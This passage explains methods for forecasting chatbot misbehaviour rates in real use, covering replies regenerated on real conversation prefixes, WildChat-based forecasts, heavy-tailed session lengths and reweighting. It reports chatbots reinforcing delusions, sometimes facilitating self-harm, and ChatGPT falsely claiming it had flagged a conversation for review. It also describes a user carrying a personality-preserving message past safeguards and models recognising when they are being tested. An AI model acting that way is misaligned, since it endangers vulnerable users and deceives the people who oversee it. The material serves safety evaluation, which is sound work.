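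Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-deployment pairs. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The simulation's rates were closer than those from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. Before the correction, the simulation's rates had been closer in 8 of 9 categories.

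### Environment errors and prefix errors

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because the new model's real conversations differ from the older ones used as prefixes. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by regenerating the model's replies inside its own conversations as well as inside GPT-5.2's.

- **Environment error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's regenerated replies in its own conversations and its real replies there. The prefixes come from the same deployment, so the environment is the main difference.
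- **Prefix error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's regenerated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations and in its own. The environment is the same, so the prefixes account for the difference.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

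OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the environment has improved. When OpenAI regenerated GPT-5.5's replies inside GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't yet show that the forecasts have improved.

Prefixes can also go out of date. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

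### Harms that appear late in a conversation

Uniform sampling includes late turns in the correct proportion, but may include too few to be useful. Suppose 1% of turns come after turn 50, and 10 in 100,000 replies that late are harmful. A sample of 200,000 prefixes would contain about 2,000 from after turn 50, which would yield 0.2 harmful replies on average.

A developer could instead draw half the prefixes from after turn 50, which would give about 10 harmful replies. Each late prefix would then need a weight of 1% ÷ 50%, or 0.02, and each earlier prefix a weight of 99% ÷ 50%, or 1.98. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling as future work on rare failures.

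Better sampling wouldn't fix a more basic limitation, since the prefix would still contain the old model's replies. Suppose a new model, left to run a whole conversation, agrees with a deluded user slightly more at every turn, and by turn 60 is telling them that their neighbours are spying on them. If the old model gently disagreed throughout, the new model gets 59 turns of disagreement as context for its one reply and may well keep disagreeing, in which case the test would miss its drift.

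Regenerating replies can also make the new model look worse than it is. An old model may have made concessions that the new one would have refused. The new model then has to continue a conversation that has already gone wrong, and its reply may be worse than any it would give in real use. Williams and colleagues call the method a "single-turn approximation" and say it may not capture how the user and the model adapt to each other over several turns.

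The paper also reports that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. It doesn't give the number of turns simulated or the harms measured. The finding is plausible for average rates, because most conversations are short and the environment caused much of the error at the time, but it is weak evidence about what happens at turn 60.

The prefix error offers a better test of drift. When GPT-5.4 replies inside its own conversations, the prefixes contain any drift its earlier replies caused, which is absent when it replies inside GPT-5.2's conversations. The largest difference between the two was only about 2.5 times, which is somewhat reassuring. But this figure is an average over all turn depths, in which a large error late in conversations can almost disappear.

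Suppose again that 1% of turns come after turn 50. A new model's late replies are harmful 0.1% of the time after the old model's prefixes and 1% of the time after its own. Its earlier replies are harmful 0.02% of the time in both cases. The overall forecast is 0.021%, and the real rate is 0.030%. The forecast is too low by a factor of ten for late turns but only 1.4 overall, which is smaller than the method's median error.

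Comparing the prefix error at each turn depth would help show whether drift contributes to it. At turn 1 there are no earlier replies, so any error must come mainly from changes in who uses the model and what they ask. If the error grew steadily with depth, drift would be a likely cause, although the users who reach late turns may also have changed. The paper and its appendices give no results by turn depth or conversation length.

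The emotional reliance forecast shows why such a breakdown would be useful. The real rate was three times the forecast, and dependence on a chatbot could plausibly build up over many turns. Drift may have contributed to the error, but it can't explain all of it, since no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment.

A breakdown by depth would also let the developer roughly estimate the any-turn rate. The developer would discard prefixes in which the old model had already given a harmful reply, then calculate the new model's harm rate at each depth from the remaining prefixes. These rates approximate the hazards, which the developer can combine with real conversation lengths. The estimate would still miss the new model's drift.

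### The WildChat version

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, but they can apply the same method to WildChat, whose users agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used five OpenAI models to regenerate the final reply in each of about 100,000 randomly sampled WildChat conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real ChatGPT use.

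The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about 3 on average. This is surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations two to three years old, but some were much worse. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. In the main paper's comparison, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

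WildChat was least accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as promising to work in the background. It also provides few prefixes from late in a conversation. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. If the sample matches WildChat as a whole, where 3.7% of conversations have more than ten turns, only about 3,700 of the regenerated replies came after turn 10. At a rate of 10 harmful replies per 100,000, an average of 0.4 of those would be harmful.

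Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, which uses synthetic multi-turn conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

This could mean that short, ordinary conversations are enough to rank models, even for serious failures. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may itself depend mostly on common problems, such as going along with requests too readily. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about rare harms or harms that take many turns to develop.

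### Final replies and random replies

Sheahan and Carroll regenerated only the final reply in each conversation, which weights turn depths differently than a uniform sample of user messages would. The share of regenerated replies at turn *t* is *P*(*L* = *t*), the share of conversations that end at that turn. In WildChat as a whole, about 59% of final replies are at turn 1, compared with 39% of all replies.

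This can produce a large error when a few conversations are very long. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 900 last 2 turns and 100 last 40. Suppose 0.05% of replies up to turn 10 are harmful, and 1% of replies after that. About 52% of all replies come after turn 10, so the true per-turn rate is 0.54%. Only 10% of final replies come that late, so an estimate from final replies would be 0.15%.

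Using only final replies can also overstate the rate. In the four-turn example, where the harmful share rises from 0.2% at turn 1 to 1.2% at turn 4, the rate is 0.53% among final replies and 0.41% among all replies, because a quarter of final replies are at turn 4, compared with 11% of all replies.

Final messages may also differ from others in content. The user might be thanking the assistant, or about to leave because it has been unhelpful. These differences would affect the estimate even if harm didn't depend on depth.

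OpenAI's sampling method seems to vary. The main paper describes a uniform sample of user messages, but the GPT-5.6 card describes a uniform sample of conversations, with only the final reply regenerated. OpenAI then estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. If the card's description is literal, the estimate is based on final replies alone, and it applies to all turns only if final replies are as likely to violate the policy as earlier ones.

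A developer who wants to test one reply per conversation can avoid the problem by choosing a random turn from each and weighting the result by the conversation's length. This gives every turn the same total weight, as in a uniform sample of messages.

### Combining real prefixes with simulated users

Regenerated replies and fully simulated conversations have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Regenerated replies | Fully simulated conversations |
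|---|---|---|
| User messages | Real | Written by a language model |
| Earlier replies | The old model's | The new model's |
| Turn depths | Match real use of the old model | Depend on the stopping rule and need weights |
| The new model's drift | Missed | Included, if the simulated user responds realistically |
| Rare situations | Appear only if the sample contains them | The tester can create them |
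| Data needed | Full text of real conversations | Scenarios, plus counts of real conversation lengths |

OpenAI used both to test GPT-5.4, with simulated users looking for mental health failures that might emerge only in long exchanges.

Real prefixes also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, 5.1% of those with regenerated replies, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests. The traditional tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios designed to provoke scheming. A long chat with a simulated user might be harder to recognise than these tests.

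A developer could combine the two methods by starting a simulation from a real prefix. To study turn 60, they could take real conversations up to turn 40, then let the new model and a simulated user continue for 20 turns. By turn 60, the new model would have 19 of its own replies in context, and the simulated user would have 40 real messages to imitate. A shorter simulation also gives the simulated user less time to become unrealistic. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated sessions became easier to tell from real ones as they got longer.

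Twenty turns may not be enough to remove the old model's influence. The developer could check by starting the simulation from turns 20, 30 and 40 and comparing the harm rates at turn 60. If the rates were similar, the starting point would probably matter little. If the rate rose as the simulated part got longer, the cause could be either the new model's drift or the simulated user's behaviour.

Running the old model can help separate these explanations. The developer already has the real continuation of every conversation that went past turn 40, so it can have the old model and the simulated user continue from the same prefixes and compare the results. If the simulated continuations contain twice as much harm as the real ones, the simulated user is probably the cause, provided the environment matches the real product. Running the new model with the same simulated user then shows how much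 harm the change of model adds.

Another option is to keep the real user messages and regenerate every reply from turn 1, leaving each of the new model's replies in the conversation. This includes the new model's drift and needs no simulated user, but the user's later messages may not make sense after the new replies. A person who wrote "yes, the second one" was answering the old model, and the new model may not have offered a choice. The approach works best when the user's messages depend little on the replies, as when someone pastes in a series of documents to translate.

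## Very long sessions

Real prefixes and simulated users can extend a test to turn 60, but some conversations last thousands of turns. How much these long conversations affect a harm rate depends on how rare they are and which rate the evaluator wants.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the share of values above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. The usual example is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum length of 1, it gives

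P(*L* > *x*) = 1 ÷ *x*ᵅ,

where α is the exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, the average conversation has 3 turns, and conversations longer than *x* hold 1 ÷ √*x* of all turns.

| Length | Conversations longer than this | Share of all turns they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 3.2% | 32% |
| 100 turns | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 turns | 0.003% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 turns | 0.0001% | 1% |

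Only one conversation in a thousand exceeds 100 turns, but those conversations contain a tenth of all turns. They are this common because the distribution of lengths has a heavy tail. If people instead had a two-thirds chance of continuing after every turn, the average would still be 3 turns, but only about 2 conversations in a billion billion would exceed 100.

Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. With an exponent of 1.5, the variance of lengths is infinite, and the error of a sample average shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 1,000 times as much data rather than 100.

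This problem is worse if later turns are riskier. Suppose the risk of a harmful reply at turn *t* is *t* × 0.01%, whatever happened earlier, so it rises from 0.01% at turn 1 to 1% at turn 100. The table includes only harm that occurs up to a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Expected harmful turns per 1,000 conversations | Any-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 turns | 1.9 | 0.17% |
| 1,000 turns | 6.2 | 0.20% |
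| 10,000 turns | 19.9 | 0.20% |

The expected number of harmful turns grows with the square root of the cut-off. If the risk could keep rising in proportion to depth, this number would grow without limit, and the evaluator's choice of cut-off would determine the answer. But the risk can't exceed 100%, which it reaches at turn 10,000. If it stayed there, the total would settle at about 40 harmful turns per 1,000 conversations. Half of those turns would come after turn 10,000, in the one conversation per million that lasts that long.

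The any-turn rate is much less sensitive to the cut-off because it counts each conversation once. Conversations above a given length can add no more to the rate than their share of all conversations, so those above 100 turns can add at most 0.1 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but it could be a large part of a rate as low as 0.2%.

### Does a real product have a heavy tail?

Real conversation lengths need not follow a Pareto distribution, and they can't follow one indefinitely, because people eventually have to stop and sleep. The example resembles WildChat for short conversations. Rounded down to whole turns, its conversations average 2.6 turns, compared with 2.5 in WildChat. In the example, 65% of conversations have one turn and 2.7% have more than ten, compared with 59% and 3.7% in WildChat. But this is little evidence about how common conversations of 500 turns are.

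An evaluator can quickly check whether conversation lengths follow a Pareto distribution by calculating the exponent from the shares of conversations that reach two different lengths. Under a Pareto distribution, the exponent is the same for any pair of lengths. At Nubank, 63.2% of conversations reached three turns, 24.0% reached six and 10.6% reached eight, so the exponent is about 1.4 between three and six turns but 2.8 between six and eight. The share falls by a larger proportion per turn as conversations get longer, which makes sense if they end when the customer's problem is solved.

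With individual lengths, the evaluator can calculate a Hill estimate, which measures the exponent from the longest conversations alone. It uses the *k* conversations longer than some threshold *u*:

α = *k* ÷ Σ ln(*L* ÷ *u*).

Suppose five conversations exceed a threshold of 40 turns, with lengths of 44, 52, 70, 110 and 300. The natural logarithms of each length divided by 40 add up to 3.94, so the estimate of α is 5 ÷ 3.94, or about 1.3. The standard error is roughly α ÷ √*k*, where *k* is the number of conversations above the threshold. Here it is 0.6, which is too large to show whether α is above 1, as it must be for the average length to be finite. With 400 long conversations and an α of 1.5, the standard error would be about 0.08. The evaluator should repeat the calculation with higher thresholds. If the estimate keeps rising, the tail is lighter than a Pareto tail.

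The Hill estimate assumes a heavy tail from the start and returns a positive exponent for any data. A generalised Pareto fit doesn't assume one. Among conversations that pass the threshold, it models the share that go on for more than *y* further turns as

(1 + *ξy* ÷ *σ*)^(−1 ÷ *ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. A positive *ξ* means a Pareto-like tail with exponent 1 ÷ *ξ*, so an exponent of 1.5 corresponds to a *ξ* of 0.67. At zero the tail is exponential, and a negative *ξ* implies a maximum length.

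The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of length follows a bell curve, is the hardest alternative to rule out. It has a finite variance, but over a limited range it can look almost the same as a Pareto distribution. A lognormal curve that matches the example at 10 and 100 turns predicts about 8 conversations per million above 1,000 turns, compared with 32 for the Pareto. Above 10,000 turns, the predictions differ by a factor of about 70. An evaluator would need roughly a million conversations to tell the two distributions apart at 1,000 turns, and a few automated accounts in the logs could still lead to the wrong conclusion.

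### Documented extreme sessions

The best evidence on extreme lengths comes from people who came to harm. Moore and colleagues collected 4,761 conversations from the chat logs of 19 people with chatbot-related delusions. The median conversation has 14 messages, or about 7 turns, but the average is about 41 turns. The longest has 5,067 messages, or roughly 2,500 turns. Ten of the 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages.

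The longest conversations didn't necessarily follow a long build-up. Of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. The 5,067-message conversation was in the first 2% of that person's history. Some histories may continue long after the worst period, which would make the longest conversation look early.

The logs also contain failures that matter even if they are rare. The participants sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

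The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the length at more than a million words. The coverage gives no count of turns, but if a message and its reply average 200 to 500 words together, a million words is 2,000 to 5,000 turns.

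Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript. He found that after Brooks realised the chatbot had been encouraging his delusions, the chatbot repeatedly told him it had flagged the conversation for review at OpenAI, which it could not do. A test would be unlikely to find this failure unless the simulated user first developed a delusion and then recovered from it.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is now suing the company.

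### Why the cases give no rate

All these cases reached researchers or reporters because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a survey that asked about harmful chatbots and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Journalists referred other participants. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They acknowledge that the sample isn't representative.

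Publicity also leads to reports of similar cases. The radio station WAER (2026) reported that another man, James, believed he had to rescue his chatbot until he read about Brooks in the New York Times and recognised his own experience. People with different delusions might never make that connection. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long conversations, but nobody knows how many went unreported.

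A developer needs to know what share of people with very long conversations come to harm. Even a complete list of harmed people would only show how many of them had very long conversations. Suppose 10,000 of a million users have a conversation of more than 500 turns, and 10 out of every 19 harmed users are among them, as in the logs. The risk for those with very long conversations is then about 0.5% if 100 of the million users come to harm and about 5% if 1,000 do, and the transcripts are equally compatible with both.

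Researchers could learn more by also collecting logs from similar people who had no problems. If 1% of them had a conversation that long, compared with 10 of the 19, the odds of having one would be about 110 times as high in the harmed group. This comparison still wouldn't show that length caused the harm, since a growing delusion can also keep someone talking. It would probably also overstate the association, because people with dramatic transcripts may be more likely to come forward.

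### Bounds beyond the turn cap

A developer can bound the effect of very long sessions the same way as for other untested lengths, and can also count the harm they contain before the turn cap. Suppose 5% of real conversations outlast the cap, and 6% of those already contain harm when they reach it. The other 95% have a harm rate of 1.6%.

If nothing harmful happens after the cap, the any-turn rate is

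0.95 × 1.6% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.8%.

If every long conversation eventually becomes harmful, it is

0.95 × 1.6% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.5%.

These bounds need no assumption about what happens after the cap, though they still depend on realistic simulations before it.

Raising the cap would narrow the bounds, and so would a defensible limit on the hazard. Suppose the developer is confident that the hazard never exceeds 1% per turn after the cap, and that the long conversations continue for another 30 turns on average. At most 26% of the conversations still free of harm at the cap would become harmful, and the upper bound would fall from 6.5% to 3.0%. The 26% limit holds even if some conversations continue for hundreds of turns, because each additional turn adds less than the one before to the chance of at least one harm.

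Bounds on the per-turn rate are much wider than bounds on the any-turn rate. In the Pareto example, only 0.1% of conversations run past a cap of 100 turns, so the any-turn rate is uncertain by at most 0.1 percentage points. But 6.7% of all turns come after turn 100. If anywhere from none to all of those turns could be harmful, the per-turn rate is uncertain by 6.7 percentage points.

### Extrapolating the hazard

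The evaluator can get a single figure instead of a range by fitting a curve to the hazard before the cap and extending it past the cap. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the hazard rises from 0.1% at turn 1 to 0.2% at turn 20, where the simulations end, and the evaluator wants the chance that a conversation still clean at turn 20 becomes harmful by turn 100.

| Assumption after turn 20 | Hazard at turn 100 | Chance of harm in turns 21–100 |
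|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Keeps rising in a straight line | 0.6% | 28% |
| Keeps doubling every 19 turns | 3.7% | 63% |

The data before turn 20 can't distinguish the straight line from the doubling curve. At turn 10, the line gives a hazard of 0.147% and the doubling curve gives 0.139%, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect. The fitted curve's confidence interval won't reflect this uncertainty, because it assumes the curve has the right shape.

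Earlier measurements suggest that extrapolating from shorter sessions could either overestimate or underestimate failures in very long ones. In the marshmallow experiments, applying the first step's hazard to later steps would have greatly overestimated failures, but two models had a late peak that a short test would have missed. Salmani and Lewis measured the safety of replies up to depth 101, or turn 51, but with persistently adversarial users.

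The conversation itself may also change at a particular depth, shifting the risk in a way that a curve fitted to earlier turns would not predict. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation outgrows it, the product has to drop or summarise the earliest messages. The risk may jump if the lost text includes a user's mention of suicidal thoughts, because the assistant no longer has the warning, or fall if it includes hundreds of turns of mutual encouragement about a delusion.

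An automatic summary could do both, depending on what it keeps. If it records "the user has discovered a new branch of mathematics", the model would treat a delusion as an established fact in every later reply.

Evaluators can look for such breaks directly by finding out how much text fills the context window and running some simulations past that point, using long messages to reach it in fewer turns. They can also run the same conversations with the full history and with an automatic summary to see whether the summary changes the harm rate.

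Memory can carry risk into a new conversation, and people sometimes carry it over by hand. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into several new conversations. A hazard curve based on turn depth would treat each of those conversations as a fresh start.

Simulated users may break down as well. A language model that has pursued one goal for 200 turns may start repeating itself, and an assistant that refused a request once will often refuse it again. The measured hazard would then flatten because the simulated user was repeating its requests, even if long conversations were no safer. A simple precaution is to measure how closely each user message resembles the earlier ones, compare this with real conversations, and discard results from depths where the simulated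 user is clearly more repetitive.

### Running more long simulations

Evaluators do not need to extrapolate to conversation lengths they can simulate. They can simulate long conversations far more often than these occur in real use, then give each one a small weight. This reduces the variance of the tail estimate without adding bias, provided that the simulated user remains realistic.

The main obstacle to simulating very long sessions is the amount of processing they require. An assistant reads the conversation so far before each reply, so without caching, the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A 1,000-turn conversation takes about 100 times as much processing as a 100-turn one. If real conversation lengths follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, sampling from it without a cap makes the expected processing per conversation infinite.

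A technique called splitting concentrates simulation effort on conversations that seem to be heading towards harm. Suppose 1,000 simulations reach turn 50 and a judge finds warning signs in 100 of them. The tester continues ten copies of each of those 100, with a weight of 0.1 per copy, and a random 100 of the other 900, with a weight of 9 each. The weights still add up to 1,000, so the estimate remains unbiased. However, copies of the same conversation share their first 50 turns, so they provide less information than separate conversations would. If the judge misses the dangerous conversations, a single harmful one with a weight of 9 can dominate the result.

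Evaluators can also make harmful replies more common in the sample and correct for it afterwards. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by creating unsafe versions of the model under test, sampling from them, and reweighting the results to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

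The method was used to estimate the probability of a harmful output for a given query. Applying it to every turn of a long conversation would be harder, because the correction for each reply is multiplied by the corrections for all earlier replies. The weights would become extremely uneven, as they did for simulated users whose labels revealed the ending.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) object in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that splitting and this kind of reweighting deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous during a test. The objection is serious for an AI agent that controls real systems, but weaker when the only person receiving harmful advice is simulated.

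### Starting from long prefixes

Another way to reach late turns without simulating all the earlier ones is to start from existing conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took conversation histories from 18 people in the delusion study and had newer models write replies to them. The main test uses extracts of up to 20 messages, or about ten turns. A model replies to each user message in the extract, but its replies are never added to the history, which always comes from the original transcript.

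In a separate experiment, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, or about 175 turns, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. The user's latest message was the same kind of disclosure in both conditions, so a test with only a short history would have made the model look safer than it was with a longer one.

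Longer histories contain more bad replies from the original chatbot, which a new model might imitate. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of length while controlling for how often the behaviour had already appeared. For GPT-5.4, every additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship-building, such as expressing romantic affinity, by about 6. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The effects on flattery and on facilitating harm weren't distinguishable from zero.

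Some of the apparent effect of depth may come from which conversations were compared. An extract can have 350 earlier messages only if it comes from late in a long conversation, and the researchers kept only cases with the full number available. If the baseline also included extracts from shorter conversations, the two groups could differ in severity as well as in the amount of context.

Variance is a small problem with long prefixes, because every test case is already deep in a conversation. Bias is a bigger problem, because the prefix still contains the old model's replies. The researchers also chose extracts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, which skews comparisons with it. The original replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, but GPT-4o, which wrote most of them, did so only 50.3% of the time when it answered the same histories again. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is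 still a large improvement on 50.3%, but comparing it with 86.2% would exaggerate the progress.

To estimate ordinary risk, a developer would need a random sample of late prefixes, whether or not anything had gone wrong in them.

### Trimming and smoothing the weights

When the simulation contains a few long conversations but far fewer than real use does, each gets a large weight and the estimate becomes noisy. The problem is worst when the simulation has a light tail and the product has a heavy one. If simulated users have a 10% chance of leaving after each turn and real lengths follow the Pareto example, a 50-turn conversation gets a length weight of 0.14, a 100-turn one gets 5, and a 200-turn one gets about 34,000. A batch of 1,000 simulations will almost never include a 200-turn conversation, so the estimate will usually omit that part of the tail. If one does appear, its weight will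 dominate the estimate.

Trimming sets a maximum weight and rescales the other weights. In a milder example, 5% of real conversations are long but only 10 of 1,000 simulated ones are, so each long simulated conversation has a weight of 5. The harm rate is 1.6% in short conversations and 20% in long ones, so the true overall rate is 2.5%. The evaluator considers limiting the weight to 2.

| | Full weights | Trimmed weights |
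|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Standard error, 1,000 simulations | 0.74 points | 0.47 points |
| Typical total error, 1,000 simulations | 0.74 points | 0.72 points |
| Typical total error, 10,000 simulations | 0.23 points | 0.57 points |

The total error combines the bias and the standard error. With 1,000 simulations, the two methods are about equally accurate. With 10,000, trimming is much worse, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias. The bias is also a problem for safety work because, if long conversations are riskier, trimming always makes the assistant look safer.

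Pareto smoothing usually adds less bias than a hard limit. The evaluator fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, so that one extreme weight no longer dominates the estimate. A fitted shape *ξ* above about 0.7 suggests that the weighted estimate is unreliable even after smoothing.

Smoothing suits weights that vary from one conversation to the next, such as those from a classifier that uses length, topic and tone. Weights based only on length are the same for every conversation of a given length, so it makes more sense to smooth the real length distribution, for example by replacing irregular counts above 50 turns with a fitted curve. Neither trimming nor smoothing can add information about lengths that the simulation never reached.

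### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to predict the worst failure among a very large number of queries from a much smaller test. The method extrapolates over the number of queries, not the number of turns.

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in a million may never produce the behaviour in a test, but its probability still measures the risk. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

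On this scale, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the one-in-100 query has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives an exponent of −4.5, so the forecast probability is about 3 in 100,000 for the one-in-10,000 query. For the one-in-100,000 query, it is about 4 in 10,000.

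Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the queries. A curve that describes typical queries well can therefore predict the worst ones poorly.

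The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed what happens to the forecast when this or the straight-line assumption fails, and divided its error into several parts:

- Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, because of how the method assigns a rarity to each score.
- Curvature in the tail makes the forecast too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly.
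- A rare kind of dangerous query that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low, possibly by a lot.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an ICML 2026 abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of this analysis, calls the usual bias towards over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". But when Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, their forecast of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for every model.

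The proposed solution is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line. In two small experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The proposal changes the model because no forecasting method can predict rare failures if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about them.

The same problem is more severe for turn depth, because turn 5 and turn 500 come from different distributions. A larger random sample of queries will eventually include the rare kind, but simulations capped at 50 turns will never include a failure that needs 500, however many the developer runs.

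The method could still help within long sessions. A developer could take 1,000 random prefixes that run past turn 100, sample many replies to each to estimate its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest probability among 100,000 such prefixes. This would account for the failure's rarity at those depths, but not for what happens at depths the prefixes don't reach.

### Reporting the tail separately

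A developer can include very long sessions in the overall harm rate or publish a separate figure for them. The main reason to separate them is that the evidence for them may be much weaker. The rate for conversations under 50 turns might come from thousands of simulations and good data on real lengths, while the rate above 500 turns might come from a handful of runs and an extrapolated curve. A single average hides that difference, and a change in the extrapolated curve could shift the average more than a real change in the assistant would.

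Separate figures are also more useful for deciding what to do. If 0.1% of conversations exceed 100 turns and 20% of those are harmful, they add only 0.02 percentage points to the any-turn rate. A product team would have little reason to act on that rate, but the 20% figure would give them a strong reason to suggest breaks or start a new conversation. Either change would affect very few users.

There are good objections to reporting very long sessions separately. Any boundary between ordinary and very long sessions is arbitrary, and a developer could choose one that moves most of the harm out of the headline figure. A rate based on 20 very long sessions would vary widely between releases. Readers may also treat the separate figure as someone else's responsibility, although a person harmed after 800 turns counts as much as one harmed after eight.

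Most of these objections apply to reporting the tail badly. A developer can set the boundary before seeing the results, keep it the same between releases, and publish the bounds for all conversations next to the separate rates. In the earlier example, the developer would report that conversations within the cap have a harm rate of 1.6%, that 5% of conversations outlast the cap, that 6% of those already contain harm by the time they reach it, and that the overall rate is between 1.8% and 6.5%. The developer should also report the shares of turns and users beyond the cap.
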